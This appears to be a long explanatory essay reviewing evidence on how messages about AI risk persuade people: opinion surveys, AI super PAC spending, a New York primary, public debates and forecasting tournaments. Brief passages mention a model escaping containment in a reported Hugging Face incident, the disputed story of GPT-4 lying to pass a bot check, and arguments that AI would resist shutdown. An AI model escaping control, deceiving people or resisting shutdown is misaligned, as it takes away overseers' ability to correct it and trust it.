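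Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one script, both or neither. The tests are useful for finding out why a message fails, but they cannot measure how many voters it would persuade.

### Quotations without the speakers' names

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, used a much larger sample. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six states. Respondents saw quotations from five public figures in random order, without the speakers' names.

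| Speaker | What the quotation said | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must make moral judgment part of their work | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI is working against ordinary workers and enriching an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The country must help its AI companies win and remove red tape | 35% |
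| Marc Andreessen | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

The two critical quotations did best, but neither warned of catastrophe. The pope asked for AI systems that reflect justice and "a genuine reverence for life", which even an enthusiastic developer could accept. Hawley's complaint was about workers and power. So the result doesn't show that a warning about extinction would beat Altman's promise of scientific progress.

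Among the optimistic quotations, Altman's did better than Andreessen's. 38% of voters agreed with Altman's and 18% disagreed, while Andreessen's split them almost evenly, 32% to 31%. Both quotations argued that AI would bring benefits, but Andreessen's also dismissed the idea that AI is a risk people should fear. A promise of better science may appeal to people who would object to being told not to worry. Participants in the dial tests were skeptical of more specific promises about health and food, so the size of the promise may also matter.

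Sacks' quotation drew more agreement than disagreement, 35% to 21%. It used the language of winning but did not name China or describe what would happen if the United States lost, so it is a weak test of the race argument.

Between 37% and 44% of voters neither agreed nor disagreed with each of the three optimistic quotations, so either side might still persuade many people. As with the ratings in the Maryland surveys, agreement with a quotation may reflect only what a person already thought. Leaving out the speakers' names kept people from siding with a speaker because they liked them, but voters in a real campaign usually know who is talking.

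Another question in the survey gives some reason to doubt that voters dismiss extreme dangers. Toscano and Stone asked when AI companies should be legally responsible for harm. If an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% would hold the company liable, about the same as the 70% who would if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. People can want a company to pay for a disaster without expecting one, but many at least took the question seriously.

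### Ranking safety messages against each other

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warning about AI would most likely make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

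They used maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so a respondent saw each message three or four times on average. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and below zero if the reverse. Unlike the ratings in the Maryland surveys, this method does not let people call every message convincing.

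Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why the existential-risk messages came last: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The survey did not test any of these explanations. The third best fits Engagious' experience with the Hugging Face story, because a real incident gives people something concrete to picture. The message test took place nine months before that story, so its existential-risk messages might do better now.

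Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, though the abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics". Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner who wanted to talk about catastrophe could reasonably start with weapons instead of extinction.

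A message that ranks low may still have an effect. Every question requires one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" answer, so the scores balance out across the 18 messages, and some theme has to come last even if all of them make people more likely to act. Existential-risk headlines had an effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, and they measured which messages people chose, not whether anyone signed a petition.

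A theme that ranks high in a survey may not lead people to act either. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat from AI as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be the most compelling theme in a survey but not the best one for a petition.

The researchers were open about wanting to mobilize the public. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They also take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look bad. But Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in earlier research, and the same team then wrote the messages. With only three messages per theme, a few badly written sentences could lower a theme's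 score. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it.

All 18 messages were safety warnings, so the test compares them only with each other and cannot show which would remain most persuasive after a reply about hype or China.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can accept unlimited donations and spend the money on advertising for or against candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, favors light national regulation of AI. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter rules. The table uses figures from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, which Koltai (2026) wrote for the investigative outlet Bellingcat shortly before the November election.

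| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Money from those funders | $125 million | $40 million |
| Super PAC aimed at Democrats | Think Big ($20 million) | Jobs and Democracy ($15.4 million) |
| Super PAC aimed at Republicans | American Mission ($20 million) | Defending Our Values ($7.9 million) |

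The amount beside each super PAC is what it received from its parent organization. Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against politicians it considered hostile, including $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown. Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the strategy worked for Fairshake because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI.

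Voters' concern about AI had not yet made it a leading election issue. In a Blue Rose Research survey cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39.

### Ads that did not mention AI

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the two networks' ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah praising the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and another in Texas calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported candidates from both parties in Texas, the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, and neither ad mentioned AI.

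These ads are weak evidence of which AI message wins. If a network helps elect someone with ads about immigration or health care, voters may not know that the ads had anything to do with AI. The donors may still get a friendly member of Congress, but they have not changed anyone's mind about regulation.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which candidates or other groups ran ads about AI or holding technology companies to account, and put the spending at about $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, by its count, Democrats and their allies ran just two ads that mentioned Big Tech. But $60 million is only about 0.5% of the more than $11 billion that Koltai reports for political advertising this election cycle.

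Most of the ads found by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, linked Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or political corruption. Some warned about AI's dangers. The group argues that the number of races with such ads is strong evidence, because campaigns test their messages before spending so much on them.

That is a reasonable argument, and the choice of themes fits the low score for existential risk in the 1,063-person test. But campaigns also copy each other, and many Democrats would have wanted to attack Trump's wealthy donors anyway. Without seeing the private tests, outsiders cannot tell whether campaigning on AI won votes or only gave candidates a new way to make a familiar accusation.

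### Paying to promote the race with China

The industry has promoted the race argument more openly outside candidate ads. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes several examples. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race in 2025. Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, but the ads are easy to verify.

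Leading the Future's stated mission includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. The group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, asked whether people would rather have the United States or China controlling AI's effects on children, privacy and jobs, Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

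In his question, Vlasto didn't deny that AI needs controlling. A few days after he spoke to Weigel, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm began running ads that called for national AI standards to protect children and jobs while letting American companies win. A viewer could agree with both the concern about AI and the race argument, so support for such a message would not show that either was more persuasive.

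Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit, Build American AI, launched in October 2025 to run ads on issues instead of candidates. Its online ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by giving their contact details. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that these ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and received 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026.

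By then the group claimed at least 500,000 supporters. If nearly all came from the ads, each cost about a dollar, and the ads produced roughly one sign-up for every 20 to 25 views. This shows that the slogan can find supporters cheaply, but not that it persuades people, because those who already wanted to beat China would be the most likely to sign up. Build American AI could learn more by showing randomly chosen users an otherwise identical ad about medical benefits and comparing the sign-ups.

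Some of the promotion came from influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 people on X who had probably been paid to share articles that mostly favored the AI industry. It traced at least two dozen AI-related campaigns to a marketing firm called Urban Legend. Most posts did not disclose that they were sponsored, but one did and named Build American AI. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI.

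Several of these campaigns promoted the sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China as a way to keep America dominant. That is an awkward message for an audience that fears China. In the dial tests, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips and using them against the United States. Campaigns can use "beating China" to argue for selling it fewer chips or more, so a voter who accepts the slogan may still reject the policy a campaign attaches to it.

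By late August, Build American AI had turned to local opposition to data centers, which had become too important for the industry to ignore. A message about China may not address people's worries about their electricity bills. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions defending data centers, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

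### The New York primary

The two networks clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Soon after he entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future made him its first target.

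An early ad against him argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Unlike many later ads elsewhere, it was plainly about AI regulation. It did not claim that the dangers of AI were imaginary.

Bores was far from the front-runner at the time, and he used the attack to present himself as someone the industry feared. The day before the vote, Michigan Public reported that the flood of ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile. Piper also thought the attack had helped him.

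But Bores lost on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Rogelberg reported that AI safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores and that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Sledge reported that the two main networks spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million on primaries nationwide. Rogelberg's higher total appears to include other groups, such as a super PAC set up by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen.

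Bores lost despite having more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but this does not necessarily mean the safety message failed. Lasher also promised to regulate AI, so a voter who wanted strict rules could choose either man. On election night, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either company on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Observers had expected him to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million in support. To tell whether the attack ads hurt or helped Bores, we would need to know how many votes he would have received without them. The supporting ads make that number harder to estimate because they reached many of the same voters.

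Adam Kovacevich, the founder of a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that neither side got what it wanted. Leading the Future had failed to stop a supporter of AI regulation from winning, and Public First could not claim to have elected a prominent champion of regulation.

### The general election and what spending can reveal

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The larger network, Leading the Future, spent modestly, mostly on safe seats.

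Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported after the election that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But a Republican can lose because voters are unhappy with the president or prefer the other candidate, and an ad that never mentioned AI gives voters no reason to treat their vote as a judgment on it.

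Victories are just as hard to interpret. Kovacevich pointed out that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. A network could therefore build an impressive record by backing candidates who would have won without its help.

The spending may also work without persuading any voters. Kovacevich and Molly White, an independent researcher who criticizes the technology industry, both said that the super PACs wanted to send a signal to other politicians. If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of an $8 million attack, Leading the Future has succeeded even if its ads would have changed few votes. Public First can likewise encourage a legislator by promising to help, and election results would not measure either effect.

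Super PACs that could afford to advertise on almost any subject often chose not to mention AI, while many Democrats attacked technology companies over living costs and corruption. These choices suggest that campaign professionals are not very confident that a catastrophe warning, or a reply to one, is the best way to win a general election. But campaigns choose messages to elect a candidate, and a different message may work best for changing opinion on AI regulation.

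### A randomized test of candidates' positions

Toscano and Stone ran an experiment that avoids some of the problems with real elections, although it tested candidates' positions rather than advertisements. They randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

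The liability position was popular with both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among voters on their own side, but not in other states. Democratic-leaning voters strongly opposed candidates who wanted to limit state laws or speed up power plants.

Toscano and Stone advise some skepticism when people say a position would change their vote. Someone may say that a position makes them less likely to support a Republican and still vote for one in November.

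The experiment also presented a policy without the arguments campaigns would use for or against it. A Republican who wanted to limit state AI laws could say that those laws would help China, and a rival could answer that they might prevent a disaster. The penalty that Toscano and Stone found in strongly Republican states might therefore be smaller or larger in a campaign where voters heard both arguments.

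## Debates in which each side answers the other

Campaign ads seldom reply to each other's arguments, but the speakers in a public debate do, and at length.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a chance to reply. The four then argued with each other for about 40 minutes before closing statements.

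Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. 92% said the debate might change their minds, which the moderator thought could be a record for the series.

The electronic voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organizers asked people for their second vote by email. Nobody outside the organization knows how many answered. In the blog post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, first gave the result as 61% to 39%, which would have been a six-point gain for the skeptics. A commenter later copied the final tally from the organizers' website, which was 64% for the motion and 36% against.

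That is a gain of three points, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the swing as 3%. Other accounts, such as Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, give 4%, because the website at first showed that number beside the tally. The commenter attributed the mismatch to rounding, which is plausible. If support had fallen from 67.4% to 63.6%, these would round to 67 and 64, but the difference of 3.8 would round to 4.

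The skeptics won under the rules, which reward the side that gains votes, whether they gained three points or four. But nearly two-thirds of those who voted afterwards still thought AI was an existential threat. The gain is also too small to be reliable. If 500 people answered the email and were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error on the 64% would be about four points, enough to account for the whole swing. People who answer an email may also differ from those who don't.

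In the 33 Munk Debates with a recorded result, the median swing is six points and the largest is 28, so a three-point swing is not unusually small. The counts are not always reliable. In 2018, the organizers announced that Steve Bannon had won over part of the audience, then corrected themselves the next day, saying opinion had not changed.

### What the skeptics argued

Shortly before the debate, its moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers about the arguments they planned to make. The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published the interviews.

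LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". Nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, he said, because nobody had built one, and the same was true of human-level AI. He made several further points:

- Human-level AI will not suddenly emerge. People will have to build it step by step, starting with weaker systems that they can test in isolation and switch off.
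- Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, and engineers can leave it out of machines.
- Malicious people will have powerful AI, but the far more numerous good people will have better AI.
- If AI turns out to be impossible to make safe, people will not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

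Mitchell's case was closer to the pure hype argument. She said AI systems are tools that people use and have no desires or agency. Her example of hype was the widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to get past an online test meant to keep out bots. According to Mitchell, a person had suggested the idea and done all the typing, and GPT-4 could not use the web. She accepted that malicious people might do harm with AI but thought society was too resilient for the harm to be existential. She also said it was "great marketing" for a company to claim that its product could destroy humanity.

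In the debate, Mitchell also raised the distraction objection, though Hoes and Gilardi later found little sign of such distraction among individual readers. Even if she had been right, the objection would not show that the motion was false. It can still sway an audience, because "poses an existential threat" may sound like a claim about what deserves attention.

The two skeptics disagreed with each other about a lot. LeCun thought researchers could reach human-level AI and make it obedient, while Mitchell thought human-level AI was still far off. Karl suspected that this helped their side, because LeCun came across as a moderate between Mitchell and the two debaters who warned of disaster. That is speculation, but the disagreement does make the vote harder to interpret, because someone who voted against the motion might have believed either that AI would stay weak or that it would become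 immensely powerful and engineers would control it.

Audiences would probably respond differently to some of these arguments now. AI systems routinely use the web, and in the Hugging Face incident a model escaped the kind of containment that LeCun had cited as a reason not to worry.

Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI could lead to disaster in more than one way. Tegmark described three: an AI that pursues a goal at odds with human interests, a person who orders an AI to kill, and a gradual loss of control as companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. Bengio said that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, since it cannot achieve the goal if someone turns it off. He admitted that he did not know when such systems would arrive and asked whether humanity could take the chance.

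A yes-or-no vote is a crude measure of how people respond to that question, because it can miss large changes in opinion. If the skeptics lowered a listener's estimate of the chance of extinction from 40% to 5%, the listener might still vote for the motion both before and after the debate, because a 5% chance is still a threat.

### What a three-point swing can hide

A few days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But three points is the net change, the difference between the shares of the audience that moved in each direction, so far more people could have changed their minds.

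In a hypothetical audience of 1,000 where everyone votes both times, 670 people agree with the motion at first and 640 at the end. The table shows three ways those totals could arise.

| What happened | Switched to disagree | Switched to agree | Changed their vote | Agree at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most minds were already made up | 30 | 0 | 3% | 64% |
| The arguments offset each other within most listeners | 30 | 0 | 3% | 64% |
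| Many people moved, in both directions | 230 | 200 | 43% | 64% |

When support for a motion falls from 67% to 64%, anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience could have changed their votes. In an audience of 1,000, the share would be 69% if all 330 people who first disagreed came to support the motion and 360 of the 670 who first agreed turned against it. At the Munk Debate, the share could even have been zero, because the second vote may not have come from the same people as the first.

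Organizers could rule out some of these explanations by linking each person's two votes. That would reveal the 430 people in the last row, but it wouldn't distinguish the first row, where listeners ignore the arguments, from the second, where the warning shifts a listener's view and the reply shifts it back to where it started.

Telling those two explanations apart would require some people to hear only one side. The organizers could have randomly assigned some ticket holders to two other halls, one with only Bengio and Tegmark and the other with only LeCun and Mitchell. If agreement had risen to 80% in the first hall and fallen to 50% in the second, that would mean both cases were persuasive and largely offset each other in the full debate. If it had stayed near 67% in both, that would mean the audience had already made up its mind. One reason to doubt the second explanation is that 92%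 said they were open to persuasion, though people like to think of themselves as open-minded.

### A debate on whether to trust AI's promise

Seven years earlier, another debate had produced a much larger swing. On March 9, 2016, Intelligence Squared U.S., a debate series since renamed Open to Debate, put the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence" to an audience at the 92nd Street Y in New York. That week, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* described the debate as basically about whether people were overselling AI, so the hype argument was nearly the motion itself.

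The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the writer Andrew Keen argued for the motion. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the biotechnology executive Martine Rothblatt argued against it. *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics* (Matsakis, 2016), originally a Vice article, reported the votes in the hall.

| Position on the motion | Before | After | Change |
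|---|---|---|---|
| For (don't trust AI's promise) | 30% | 59% | +29 |
| Against (trust it) | 41% | 30% | −11 |
| Undecided | 29% | 11% | −18 |

If the same people voted both times, at least 29% of them changed their answer, because support for the motion rose by 29 percentage points. The published totals don't show whether anyone switched sides. All of the undecided could have joined Lanier and Keen while 11% of the audience moved from trusting AI to being undecided, or 18% of the audience could have joined them from the undecided and 11% from the other side. At least one person did switch sides, because Matsakis herself came intending to defend AI's future and voted for the motion at the end.

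The motion's wording may have inflated the swing. Open to Debate's transcript shows that the moderator warned the audience to be careful because the motion had "a negative in it". An attendee who wrote about the evening for IEET, Hughes' own institute, remembered people being confused. Some who distrusted AI might have voted against the motion by mistake at first and corrected themselves later. The attendee also suggested that people could have misreported their first vote to help their side. These explanations suited the attendee, who thought Hughes and Rothblatt had argued better, but they are reasonable. Neither easily explains why so few people remained undecided.

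An online poll had the opposite result, with 57 votes for the motion and 87 against. It had only 144 self-selected voters and no published first vote for comparison, so it shows little about persuasion. But it suggests that the people in the hall were not typical of everyone interested in the debate.

The winning side combined the hype argument with warnings about jobs. Lanier admired the engineering of AI and worked on it himself, but he compared the stories people told about it to a religion. He said automatic translation seems like the work of an independent mind only because people forget the millions of human translators whose work it copies. He also warned that this fantasy could cause needless unemployment, and Keen asked what would happen when machines took over most jobs. A listener could vote for the motion because AI was less impressive than its promoters claimed, or because it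 was powerful enough to put people out of work.

In Toronto the hype argument was a reply to a warning, but in New York the two were on the same side, against the benefits argument. Hughes and Rothblatt promised longer lives, treatments for dementia and "abundance and leisure for all". Hughes also made a version of the race argument, saying that pessimism in democracies would not stop China, North Korea or other authoritarian governments from using AI. Their side lost the vote badly, though nobody can tell from the result how much the race argument helped or hurt them.

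The side that doubted AI's powers raised its share of the vote by 29 points in New York but by only about three in Toronto. One difference is that New York's ballot had an "undecided" option, which 29% chose, and people without an opinion are easier to win over. Toronto's audience had to pick a side at the start. By June 2023, they had also had months of headlines about ChatGPT and extinction to help them form a view.

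### A survey that followed individuals at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matlinks each person's answers from before a book talk to their answers after it, which the debate organizers had not done. The talk took place at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could end humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

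Kestin and Soares call the conversation "two-sided" because Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. But no skeptic was on stage to argue that the danger was exaggerated, and Soares could answer every objection, so it was not a debate between equals.

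About 180 people came. The researchers surveyed 129 of them beforehand and 113 afterwards, and could match 89 who answered both times. Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher range after the event, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

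These figures also show that a net vote can miss many changes of opinion. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net gain of about seven people, but 35 people changed their answers. Nearly all of them moved in the same direction, so the gap wasn't caused by large opposing shifts cancelling out.

The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject, as the table shows. (One further participant had heard nothing at all about it.)

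| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower initial level of worry does not explain why newcomers moved more. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. People who already knew the arguments seldom changed their answers, as one would expect if they had weighed the case before they arrived.

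Missing answers could have exaggerated the overall shift. Forty people, nearly a third of those who took the first survey, had no matching second one. If Soares had failed to convince them and they left early, the 89 who remained would look more persuadable than the whole audience. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the share who moved upward would still be 22%, down from 33%.

The participants had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after listening to the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, so he had an interest in the result.

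### Forecasters who argued for months

All these audiences listened for an evening at most. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran two projects in which people who disagreed about AI exchanged arguments for weeks or months and gave their estimates as probabilities.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022 and described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023). The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting near-term events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams that eventually combined the two groups.

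The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to see who was right about extinction, and if extinction happened, no one would be alive to collect a prize for predicting it. For such questions, it rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. That gave them a reason to understand the other side, but it is a weaker incentive than being scored against the actual outcome.

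After months of argument, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, and arguing had hardly brought them closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues called it puzzling that the participants had failed to persuade each other even though they were offered rewards for doing so.

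These forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT, and in some of the shorter-term ones both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

A person can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control, so the experts were not necessarily right about extinction as well. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no clear overall difference in accuracy between the two groups, and participants' accuracy on those questions was not related to how worried they were about the long term.

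The second project, in the spring of 2023, looked for the reasons behind the deadlock. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported on an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read background material, discussed it and tried to work out what would change their minds.

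In a debate between people worried about AI and skeptics, the worried group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the skeptics finished with 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially toward the other. The organizers doubted that misunderstanding was the main cause of the remaining disagreement, since the participants had spent weeks considering each other's arguments.

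The study also tested whether the two sides expected different things in the next few years. Participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

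So the groups could agree on what was likely to happen by 2030, or watch a prediction come true, and still disagree about the danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues traced much of the dispute to broader views of the world. An evening's debate is unlikely to change these. The skeptics tended to expect gradual change and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical reasons to think a new kind of intelligence would break with past patterns.

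These results are not a guide to public opinion. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, and people with firm views on AI are the least likely to abandon them. The participants resemble the experts in the Harvard audience much more than the newcomers. Neither project included people who heard only one side, so the estimates may have stayed the same because the arguments were unpersuasive or because each one received an equally good reply.

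The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. The question covered large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the longer period alone may not explain why the answers were closer. Still, most of the skeptics evidently thought the danger was real. But they thought disaster this century was very unlikely, so a debate motion without a date would have left them unsure how to vote.
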